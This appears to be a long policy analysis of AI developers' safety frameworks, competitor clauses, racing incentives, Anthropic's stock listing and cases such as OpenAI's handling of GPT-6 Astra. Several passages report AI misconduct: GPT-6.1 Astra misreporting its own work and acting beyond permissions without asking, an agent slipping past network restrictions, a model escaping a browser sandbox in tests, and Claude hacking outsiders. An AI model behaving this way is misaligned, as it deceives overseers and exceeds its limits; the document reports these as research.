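Each developer also judges for itself whether the argument that safety requires it to keep up with the leaders applies. The argument works only for a company that is more careful than whoever would take its place, and few executives think their own company is the careless one. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because of concerns about safety, as the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) recounts, and their new company became another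 competitor. The Future of Life Institute's grades for safety frameworks provide a limited outside check. By those grades, xAI would have trouble making the argument, while Anthropic's advantage over OpenAI is small.

### A race between two companies

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on one another, provides a simple model of the problem. Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to keep expensive safeguards or relax them. The payoffs below are invented, with A's listed first in each pair.

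| | B holds | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A relaxes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds, A gets 4 by relaxing and 3 by holding. If B relaxes, A gets 2 by relaxing and 1 by holding. Whatever B does, A does better by relaxing, and the same is true for B. So both relax and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each by holding.

A promise of the form "I hold if you hold" can change this, but only if each company can check on the other. Suppose B makes that promise and has a chance *q* of noticing in time if A relaxes. If B notices, it relaxes too and A gets 2. Otherwise B keeps holding and A gets 4. On average, A gets 2*q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 − 2*q* by relaxing and 3 by holding, so A does at least as well by holding only if *q* is at least one half.

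False alarms make agreement even harder. If B has a chance *f* of wrongly concluding that A has relaxed, A's average payoff from holding falls to 3(1 − *f*) + *f* = 3 − 2*f*. A then holds only if *q* − *f* is at least one half. If B catches 80% of lapses (*q* = 0.8) but also suspects an honest rival 40% of the time (*f* = 0.4), A gets a higher average payoff by relaxing.

Companies that expect to race many times have another reason not to relax their safety commitments. If relaxing once destroys all trust, company A gains 1 today but loses 1 in every later round, so it loses overall unless it values the present much more than the future. But a company may think that the first developer to automate its research will win permanently. It would then expect no later rounds in which lost trust could hurt it, so agreements are hardest to keep when Anthropic's AI-research threshold is supposed to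 matter most.

These payoffs assume that each company's favourite outcome is to relax while its rival holds. A company that cared mainly about safety would prefer both to hold. If its payoff is 4 when both hold and 3 when it relaxes alone, it does best to hold when its rival holds, but still does best to relax when its rival relaxes. Two such companies could easily keep an agreement once they could check on each other.

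Anthropic's argument depends on the company being safety-minded, but its harshest critics think it wants to win. Outsiders can't settle this by watching what Anthropic does while its rivals keep developing AI, since a company of either kind would do the same. They could learn more from how hard Anthropic works to help outsiders check its conduct, and letting in METR's evaluators counts in its favour. If OpenAI admits evaluators on similar terms, as it has promised, the evaluators could tell each company whether the other is keeping its word without revealing the other's secrets. Competition law could still be an obstacle, because rivals that agree to delay their products can look like a cartel.

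### What the competitor clauses require

A competitor clause makes a developer's precautions depend on what its rivals do. The table lists the competitor clauses of three companies. OpenAI's comes from its 2025 framework, and Google DeepMind's comes from the versions of its framework published in 2025.

| Clause | What ends or weakens the duty | If the company can't tell what rivals are doing |
|---|---|---|
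| Anthropic, when it leads | It no longer believes it has a significant lead | No duty to delay |
| Anthropic, when rivals are careful | Any rival with a similarly capable model can't show that it has contained catastrophic risk | No duty to delay |
| Anthropic, when a rival has a better safeguard | Matching the safeguard would cost Anthropic more than it cost the rival | No duty to match it |
| OpenAI | OpenAI confirms that a rival has High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards | OpenAI keeps its safeguards |
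| Google DeepMind | Other developers don't adopt similar protocols | Not specified |

When Anthropic is clearly ahead with a model past the AI-research threshold, it can delay without falling behind, so a duty to delay is a relatively small burden. But the duty lasts only as long as the lead. If a rival is three months behind and keeps working, Anthropic may resume after about three months even if it has not made its model safe.

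Anthropic's clause for careful rivals is a version of "I hold if you hold" in which several rivals must all hold. If five rivals have the relevant models and each independently has an 80% chance of being able to show that it has contained catastrophic risk, the chance that all five can is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The clause also requires "strong evidence" of this, and developers keep much of the relevant evidence secret. Anthropic removed most of the important evidence on acceleration from METR's November report, so a rival with the same clause would have struggled to apply it to Anthropic.

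The clause about copying a better safeguard avoids the dilemma because it covers only measures that are no more expensive for Anthropic than for the rival. It can help spread cheap improvements but has little to do with stopping.

OpenAI's clause allows it to lower its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that another developer has released or built a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. When nobody knows exactly what rivals are doing, which is the usual situation, OpenAI must keep its safeguards, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay.

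This makes OpenAI's clause the better one as written, although OpenAI's management decides what counts as confirmation. The minimum standard it sets can also fall, because being more protective than another developer is easy if that developer has almost no safeguards.

In a clause of its safety framework, Google DeepMind reasons that some safeguards do society much less good unless everyone adopts them. For example, a thief doesn't need to break into a company that secures its model weights well if he can copy an equally capable model from a careless one. The clause doesn't specify how many other developers must adopt similar protocols, or how Google DeepMind would find out whether they had. A reader therefore can't tell which of its plans Google DeepMind would still carry out if one rival refused to do the same.

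#### Marginal risk

Developers who rely on competitor clauses are usually reasoning about marginal risk, the risk that one developer's model adds to what everyone else's models already pose. In the example of the attacker and the five models, each company's model adds only about 3 percentage points of the 97% chance, so all five could honestly report a small marginal risk. Together they would report about 16 points, and no company would count the remaining 81 or so.

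In its first framework, from February 2025, Meta based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Under that test, two companies that released equally dangerous models could each say that its own model did not uniquely enable one.

Anthropic requires itself to disclose more when it relies on marginal-risk reasoning. If it finds that the risk from the whole industry is high and justifies going ahead partly by its own small share of that risk, its risk report must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its judgement, what good it does by continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. This rule is sensible, because a company that says it can't fix a problem alone should show that it is trying to get others to help. But the rule applies only if Anthropic rates the industry's risk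 as high, which gives the company some reason to rate it lower.

The clauses in one developer's framework can also lead other developers to loosen theirs. GovAI preferred that Anthropic be honest about its limits rather than make commitments it wouldn't keep, but worried that other companies would use the February revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Investors and the stock market listing

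Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that the company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and that trading opened at $111.50.

Anthropic has to grow to pay for what it has already ordered. The Tech Portal puts the company's commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, so a full year at that rate would bring in about $67.8 billion, slightly less than the payments due. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of Anthropic's infrastructure costs are fixed. Slow growth could therefore leave the company short of cash or in default.

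Anthropic told investors that new models drive usage and revenue, and that staying at the frontier means releasing them continuously (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). It released a new version of Opus ten days after Amodei published his essay calling on the industry to slow down. This reliance on new models makes a long pause far more expensive for Anthropic now than in 2023, when it first promised to pause.

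Anthropic's investors can't simply vote for faster releases. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which the seven co-founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated public purpose. This protects directors who choose safety over profit but doesn't require them to make that choice.

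The share price can still influence Anthropic's leaders. The company may need to sell more shares, and its staff own many of the existing ones. The co-founders can't sell theirs for up to 365 days. Anthropic's next risk report is due by February 2027, so its chief executive will have to approve a public judgement about its riskiest research while he holds shares he can't yet sell.

Selling shares also encourages candour, because investors can sue over a prospectus that leaves out an important risk. Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to its prospectus that it had met its AI-research threshold, although its own policy would have let it wait until the February risk report to discuss this. Securities law seems to have prompted the earlier disclosure.

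Anthropic's prospectus has 93 pages of risk factors, nearly a third of the total, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Zvi nevertheless thinks it plays down the danger and presents Anthropic as a fairly normal company. The number of pages is a poor guide to how frankly the prospectus treats the danger, since lawyers add warnings partly to protect a company from lawsuits. Anthropic's comments on money are more informative. Wang and Soni report that it described the returns on its safety spending as unclear, and said that safety competed with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds. Anthropic had said earlier that safety work used about 6% of its research computing power in a sample week in July. It also told investors it believed the market would reward safety, though it seems to hope this is true without being able to show it.

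On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", he said in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Taken literally, this is close to the promise Anthropic removed from its policy in February. It is also hard to reconcile with Zvi's reading of the prospectus, which is that Anthropic will slow the frontier only if the whole industry does. Amodei could resolve the conflict by proposing an amendment to the policy. Until he does, outsiders should give more weight to the written policy, which the company's board approved.

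OpenAI has put off some of this pressure. It filed confidentially to go public in June 2026, but the Los Angeles Times reports that Sam Altman has signalled it won't go ahead while safety risks are mounting. Google and Meta have been public companies for years, but they can pay for AI out of their advertising profits, so a delayed model would threaten them less than it would Anthropic.

### Customers and staff

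A few large customers can have a lot of influence over a developer. Two customers provided about $1.1 billion of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, nearly a quarter of the total, and the Los Angeles Times reports that neither had a long-term contract.

Customers often want looser safeguards. Amodei says in the reply reproduced by Zvi that competitors sometimes win business by advertising that their models are more permissive about biology. Zvi notes that the prospectus also discusses problems with Fable's data retention. Businesses with confidential data presumably prefer a model whose developer keeps none of it.

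Customers also dislike models that misbehave. Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate question for investors was what misbehaviour meant for AI companies' ability to grow. A business won't let an agent run its accounts if the agent might break into another company's computers. This gives developers a good commercial reason to make models reliable for the people who pay for them. They have less commercial reason to protect strangers whom a customer might harm, because a filter that stops a terrorist doesn't improve the product for honest customers.

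Staff have a lot of leverage for a small group. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, and Zvi cites revenue of over $6.6 million per employee over the previous year. A company that depends this much on each employee can't easily ignore a group that threatens to leave. Some employees take extreme risks seriously. Wang and Soni report that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing humans within the next decade above 10%. A firm safety framework helps to recruit and keep such people. But employees who own shares also have a lot to lose from a long delay, and public evidence doesn't show which consideration matters more when Anthropic revises its policy.

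### Courts and governments

Lawsuits can make a company pay for harm it would otherwise ignore. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. But liability works badly for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a catastrophe did $10 trillion of damage, a company worth $2 trillion could cover at most a fifth of it, and it would probably lose much of its value before the case reached court. Insurance doesn't solve this problem. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic incident.

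The state laws and the threat of lawsuits both give companies a reason to avoid precise promises. But a company that lacks a safeguard all its competitors have may look negligent. Developers can address both concerns by adopting the usual safeguards and describing them vaguely, and judging by their frameworks, many seem to have done this.

Each developer can also be harmed by the others' mistakes. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This shared risk gives careful companies a reason to want common standards, but it also gives every company a reason to appear to have standards, which is much easier than having them.

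The Pentagon objected that Anthropic's limits on military use were too strict, while the June 2026 government order that led the company to suspend Fable 5 came after a complaint that its safeguards were too weak. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models.

Anthropic kept its military limits in the Pentagon dispute but tightened Fable 5's safeguards in response to the June order. The order had shut off its best product, while the Pentagon dispute mainly threatened its government business, so the different responses may partly reflect how much each dispute cost the company. They are also consistent in principle, since a company can refuse to loosen its rules and still agree to fix a weakness in them.

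A developer in a dispute with the government can also lose business from other customers. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, avoid its products or demand extra contractual protection. That risk gives other developers a reason not to write restrictions on military use that go beyond the law. OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's wording, though they may have agreed with it anyway.

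### Safety as a brand and as a barrier to rivals

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's listing, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. They say the company uses "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public but has quietly weakened its pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to the nonprofit's own newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

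The signatories disagree about almost everything else. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants to stop the race to superhuman AI, while Guillaume Verdon is known for arguing that AI should advance faster. They would presumably want opposite changes to Anthropic's policy. Some signatories also have commercial interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, whose business depends on models that anyone can download. The breadth of the coalition is therefore weaker evidence for its criticism than it looks, though the criticism may still be right.

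Some of the charges are better supported than others. Anthropic did weaken its pledge to pause, but "quietly" is unfair, since it announced and explained the change. The accusation of racing has good support. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that Anthropic told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next and gives the company a competitive advantage. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained in The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) that Anthropic's leaders boast of this "in private". They had already said it in a public filing, which supports the accusation of racing but weakens the claim that they were hiding it.

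Anthropic didn't immediately respond to The National's questions about the statement. In October, Amodei had answered similar criticism from Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI regulation, by listing decisions that he said the company had made for safety at a financial cost. The table lists six of them. The costs come from Amodei's reply in thezvi, and the last column adds a way each decision could also have benefited Anthropic.

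| Choice | Cost, according to Amodei | Possible benefit to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting California's SB 53 | Political danger when regulation was unpopular | Rivals had to publish frameworks, as Anthropic already did |
| Strict biology filters | Frustrated scientists and lost sales | Less risk of a scandal or lawsuit |
| Releasing Mythos-class models only to selected partners at first | Much of a lead of several months | Less risk of an incident that brings harsh regulation |
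| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | Serious danger to the company's future | A stronger reputation among staff and the public |
| Supporting limits on chip exports to China | Trouble with partners it depends on | Slower Chinese competitors |
| Refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control | Significant short-term business | Fewer chances for rivals to copy its models |

A choice that serves the company can still be good for safety, and safeguards that pay for themselves are the most likely to last. The more serious limitation of Amodei's list is that, apart from the delayed general release, these choices have little to do with how fast Anthropic builds more capable models. They show that Anthropic will give up sales, which is real evidence against the idea that its safety work is only marketing. But Amodei says the company's strategy depends on staying at the frontier, and nothing on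 the list shows that it would give that up.

According to thezvi, Amodei agreed with Calvin that Anthropic could have better handled three matters, including a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfigured test for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, and a leaked draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. But he defended the February revision and the separate compliance framework as necessary for flexibility.

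The draft bill is the best evidence for the charge of self-serving regulation. Mint reports that the Center for AI Safety also alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. Both claims could be true if they are about different bills or clauses.

Critics also suspect that large developers want expensive rules because small ones can't afford to comply. The existing state laws don't fit this suspicion well, since they require frameworks only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. The rules could still favour the largest companies over medium-sized ones. A $5 million audit would cost a company just above the threshold 1% of its revenue, but it would cost Anthropic only about 0.015% of the $33.2 billion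 it earned in the first nine months of 2026. Strict rules on protecting model weights would also affect developers who publish their weights far more than those who sell access, as Anthropic does.

### What happened in the chemical industry

The chemical industry faced a similar problem after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. The public blamed the whole industry, and stricter regulation seemed likely. In the late 1980s the American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which required the association's members to commit to common principles and practices on safety, pollution and openness with the public.

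In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme worked. American law required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so King and Lenox could compare members of the programme with other chemical companies, allowing for factory size and type of work. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members did not improve faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly.

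King and Lenox attribute this to the lack of explicit penalties. A company that joined could benefit from the programme's reputation without paying to clean up its factories, and the companies with the worst records had the most to gain from doing so. The Seoul commitments had the same weakness, since a developer could sign and then publish a vague framework or none at all, as several did.

The comparison has limits. Companies chose whether to join the association, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the study couldn't measure. The study also measured routine pollution, whereas frontier safety frameworks are meant to prevent rare disasters. And a dozen prominent AI developers can watch one another more easily than a large trade association can watch all its members, so a developer that falls short would find it harder to rely on the group's reputation.

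Responsible Care later added outside certification, and California can now fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so both industries have moved away from relying on goodwill alone. AI still has no counterpart to the chemical industry's emissions reports. California receives some reports of serious incidents and internal risks but keeps much of this confidential. A researcher repeating King and Lenox's study with AI developers would therefore have to rely largely on what the companies chose to publish.

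## Whether frameworks have changed what developers do

A safety framework has an effect only if the company acts differently than it would have without one. If a company adds a filter because its framework requires it, but would have added it anyway to avoid a scandal, complying with the framework did not change what the company did. The effect can also be bad, for instance if staff stop worrying about any model that falls below a threshold.

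Nobody can observe what a company would have done without its framework, but in each case one can examine what the framework required at the time, what the company did, how much that cost, and what else could explain it. A precaution is good evidence of an effect if the framework required it, it was expensive, and nobody outside the company was demanding it. There is almost no evidence of an effect when a company takes a cheap precaution during a scandal.

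### Anthropic's precautionary safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic called its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 precautionary, but on a plain reading its policy required them before it could release the model. As Anthropic explained at the time, the policy required stronger safeguards for any model that it had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below a threshold. Anthropic couldn't show this for Opus 4, so the requirement applied.

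The word "precautionary" may still have mattered for other promises. Anthropic had promised to define its tests for the next safety level before it had a model at ASL-3, but had dropped that promise two months earlier. One reader discussing the article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked whether Anthropic had technically avoided breaking the original promise by only treating Opus 4 as if it had reached ASL-3.

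Anthropic had started preparing well before it tested the finished model. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet that its next most advanced model would get the safeguards even if nobody had shown they were necessary. It wanted them ready before they were required and expected to need practice. Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried.

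Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day under the older, weaker standard, because the model had improved less and did not approach the threshold. Anthropic treated the two models differently because of their results on the tests that its policy called for. A general wish to look careful would not explain the difference, since it would have applied equally to both.

One of the safeguards, a filter that checked what users typed and what Opus 4 wrote, used extra computing power and blocked some legitimate requests. Anthropic also reported more than 100 security controls. Two people had to authorise access to the model's weights, and the company began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them. The weights are very large files, so a thief who can copy them only slowly is more likely to be caught. Anthropic described the filter's overhead as moderate but published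 no figure for the safeguards' total cost. It had also narrowed the security standard eight days before the release.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, strengthened their safeguards that year because they couldn't rule out that their new models might help someone make biological weapons. All three companies had frameworks with a biological threshold, so the frameworks may have caused this. But the companies could also have done the same without frameworks, because they noticed the same danger and feared the same scandal.

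Developers without a framework offer some comparison. DeepSeek has none, and its V3.1 model refused only 5.6% of the dangerous biology prompts in SecureBio's test. The lack of a framework is only one possible reason, because DeepSeek also publishes its weights, which makes filters largely useless, and operates under a different government.

Even so, the ASL-3 case is the best evidence that a framework has changed a developer's conduct. The policy required the safeguards, and the company paid for them and began work months in advance, although no incident had prompted it.

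It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's framework caused the delay of its first open-weight model in years. In July 2025 Sam Altman postponed the release indefinitely for more safety checks, saying the company could not take the model back once it was out, according to Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ*. OpenAI's framework called for a new assessment before the company published a model's weights. But Aidan Clark, its vice-president for research, also said his team needed more time to perfect the model, and OpenAI had already postponed it once. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, in August.

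### OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI decided on the night of 6 August 2026 that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in its Astra model, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Axios said this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on a model because of its cyber abilities.

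OpenAI was also dealing with the attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. The table sorts OpenAI's main acts of restraint between July and September by the reasons the company gave.

| When | What OpenAI did | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the attack | Paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The attack |
| The following weeks | Paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release, for two weeks | The attack, though OpenAI also cited the early evidence about Astra |
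| From 7 August | Paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security controls, and monitored every use of Astra with tools | The framework's Critical level |
| Until 28 August | Held back its largest reinforcement learning run | Both |
| From September | Limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers | The framework's Critical level |
| Late September | Paused training, testing and other use of its most capable models with tools | An agent had slipped past network restrictions |
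| 28 September | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's results on alignment tests |

The monitoring rules are the clearest sign that the framework itself had an effect. After the attack, OpenAI required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol used tools in training or testing. Once it suspected that Astra was Critical, it extended the requirement to all of Astra's tool use. The attack alone can't explain why OpenAI treated Astra more strictly than Sol, although it probably made managers more willing to apply the framework strictly.

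OpenAI also began blocking staff from using a new Astra-class model until it had passed an alignment evaluation, according to OpenAI's safety overview. This is a substantial change because the company's researchers want to use the newest model as soon as it works.

It is less clear whether OpenAI met the framework's strictest requirement. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that fell short of its new controls, let the rest continue, and restarted the largest run on 28 August. Four days later it declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient. By then it had already written the standards that made a full halt unnecessary. The rule ought to work this way if the standards are good, but OpenAI wrote them in a few weeks, with a valuable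 model waiting, and its own management judged whether they were good enough.

The evidence about Astra's abilities made a more convenient conclusion hard to justify. In tests OpenAI describes, experts had the model attack a hardened browser, and it broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a web file. Another test involved flaws in Google's V8 software that others had recently disclosed, and Astra found and used two more that nobody had reported. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but its decision about Astra doesn't show how it would use the framework when the evidence is less clear.

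Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the delay was, because the company hadn't announced a release date. Astra began reaching customers on 3 September, 27 days after OpenAI's first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got it first and that paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days.

The limits on cyber work lasted longer and probably cost more, since security companies would presumably pay well for those abilities. OpenAI also warned ordinary users that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts seeking forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

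A company might have done much of this without a threshold. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, yet Anthropic at first released its Mythos-class models, which are very good at finding software flaws, only to selected partners. OpenAI might likewise have restricted Astra just because releasing it freely was obviously dangerous. The framework probably added a fixed point at which OpenAI had to consider the danger, and a public label that would have made it embarrassing to carry on as before.

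Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, saw the August pause as a good sign. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argues that pacing AI development means developers giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a fixed delay. The article says market pressure may not always allow this, and lists several senior people in safety and ethics who had recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke.

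### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it wouldn't, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model wrote better and was less likely to give up on a long task. But it was also more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

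These faults may be related. An agent that keeps going when a task gets hard is more useful, but also more likely to go past a limit the user meant it to respect. Saachi Jain, who now heads safety systems at OpenAI, described the problem as a trade-off in remarks quoted in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). She said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users.

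Jain was describing a standard for alignment, and OpenAI didn't publicly attribute the decision to the Preparedness Framework. The framework could still have mattered indirectly. A successor to Astra would presumably have similar cyber abilities, and at the Critical level OpenAI needs safeguards against a model's unauthorised actions as well as against malicious users. OpenAI would have had trouble showing that its safeguards against unauthorised actions were adequate for a model that ignored the limits of its task.

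OpenAI also had an ordinary commercial reason not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. A business can't rely on an agent that gives a false account of its own work, so the product was defective even for customers unconcerned about catastrophic risks. Political pressure was also high. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that a Senate subcommittee was due to hold a hearing on rogue agents that week. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

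The decision was expensive, since OpenAI lost a major product just before its annual developer conference. But it didn't lose the whole investment, because it kept the base model for later versions of GPT-6 and planned to correct the behaviour with more reinforcement learning. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's internal tests can stop a release, but much weaker evidence that the published framework can.

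The pause on tool use in late September, by contrast, was a response to an incident. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that an agent found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions, and that the company then stopped that training run and halted similar work while it investigated. Any company with competent security staff might have done the same without a framework.

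### Anthropic's postponed training run

Anthropic's delay in late 2026 had no such trigger, at least by the company's account. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Dario Amodei announced that pre-training of the company's next frontier model would begin in January 2027 instead of November 2026. Anthropic wanted to protect its model weights better and raise its alignment standards before starting. HuffPost Greece adds that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

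The policy didn't require this. The duty to delay when Anthropic is clearly ahead hardly applied, since Amodei described the leading American developers as often only a few months apart. Anthropic also didn't claim that the duty that applies when rivals are careful was in force.

The framework may still have shaped what Anthropic did during the delay. The policy lists ambitious security projects among the company's plans for when it crosses the AI-research threshold, and Anthropic had told investors in November that it had crossed that threshold. While the release was delayed, it built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and moved more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, in addition to dozens it had already moved. The later group made up about 2% of its staff but included some senior technical leaders.

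Amodei also reported that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and said this was typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry. It is hard to say how exposed the company had been without knowing how serious the flaws were. But judging by the number of issues, the long list of ASL-3 controls from 2025 seems to have been a poor guide to how secure its systems were.

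A six-week delay matters when rivals are a few months behind, and Anthropic has enormous fixed bills for computing power. But it can use that computing power for other work during the delay, and outsiders have little way of checking how firm the November date was. The announcement also supported Amodei's argument, made in the same essay, for laws to control the pace of AI development. HuffPost Greece, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic's shares rose 8%. Investors evidently didn't panic, though one day's trading can't show what they thought of the delay.

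This case suggests that a developer may hold back even when no rule or scandal forces it to, so it gives little support to the idea that written rules are what make developers hold back.

### Late tests and missing documents

Companies have also fallen short of their own rules. Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy is the most candid record, because the company itself listed its four lapses. However, it then changed the rules in three of those cases.

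The late round of tests is mild evidence that the rule worked, since Anthropic missed its deadline by only three days and did so partly because its staff were improving the tests.

The gaps in the tests were more serious. Some tests didn't let the model reason step by step before answering, or didn't give it several attempts and count the best one. Both are basic ways of finding out what a model can do, and without them a dangerous model can look safe. Anthropic judged it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models' abilities. Still, its policy depended on good tests and hadn't ensured that they were done. Anthropic concluded from the review that it needed more flexible rules and a better way to track whether it was following them.

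xAI missed a simpler deadline. In its draft framework of February 2025, it promised a revised version within three months. It published one in August, more than three months late, having released Grok 4 in July. Whatever else the draft achieved, finishing it evidently wasn't a condition for releasing a more capable model.

Google and OpenAI were late with documents that outsiders need to check a release. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, Google's name for a system card, about three weeks later. Google described the first release as experimental, though the public could already use the model. OpenAI launched its research agent, deep research, in early February 2025 and published the system card more than three weeks later. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model wasn't a frontier model.

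Neither company necessarily broke its framework, and both may have run the right tests on time. But when a card arrives three weeks late, no one can use it to judge whether the release was wise until many people are already using the model. Both companies also relied on labels they had applied themselves. If a developer can avoid or postpone a report by calling a model "experimental" or "not frontier", its promise to publish one gives outsiders much less assurance than it seems to.

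### How companies kept their White House commitments

The most systematic study of whether AI companies keep their commitments is about the voluntary ones they made to the White House. Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments covered testing, sharing information, protecting model weights, rewarding people who report flaws, marking AI-generated content, public reporting, research on risks to society, and using AI to address major social problems.

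*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. The researchers looked for answers in what each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024. For each question, a company scored one point if its documents showed it had done what the question described, and zero if they didn't or if the researchers found no documents.

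The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The next five after OpenAI were Google, Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, which each scored at least 60%. All six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Companies that signed early generally scored higher than those that signed late.

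Companies scored an average of 17% on protecting model weights, or about 8 passes in 48 checks, and 11 companies, including Meta and NVIDIA, scored zero. Several signatories had a reasonable excuse, since they mostly build products on other companies' models and have few weights of their own to protect. Meta had a weaker excuse because, although it publishes the weights of many of its models, the commitment also covered unreleased weights.

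A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because only the commitment on public reporting required it to publish anything. It may also have good reasons not to disclose how it detects disloyal staff. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they argue that companies could usually reveal more without harming their security or their business. The scores therefore reflect both what companies did and how much they chose to disclose. A company could raise its score by publishing a safety framework that described its existing security, even if it made no improvements.

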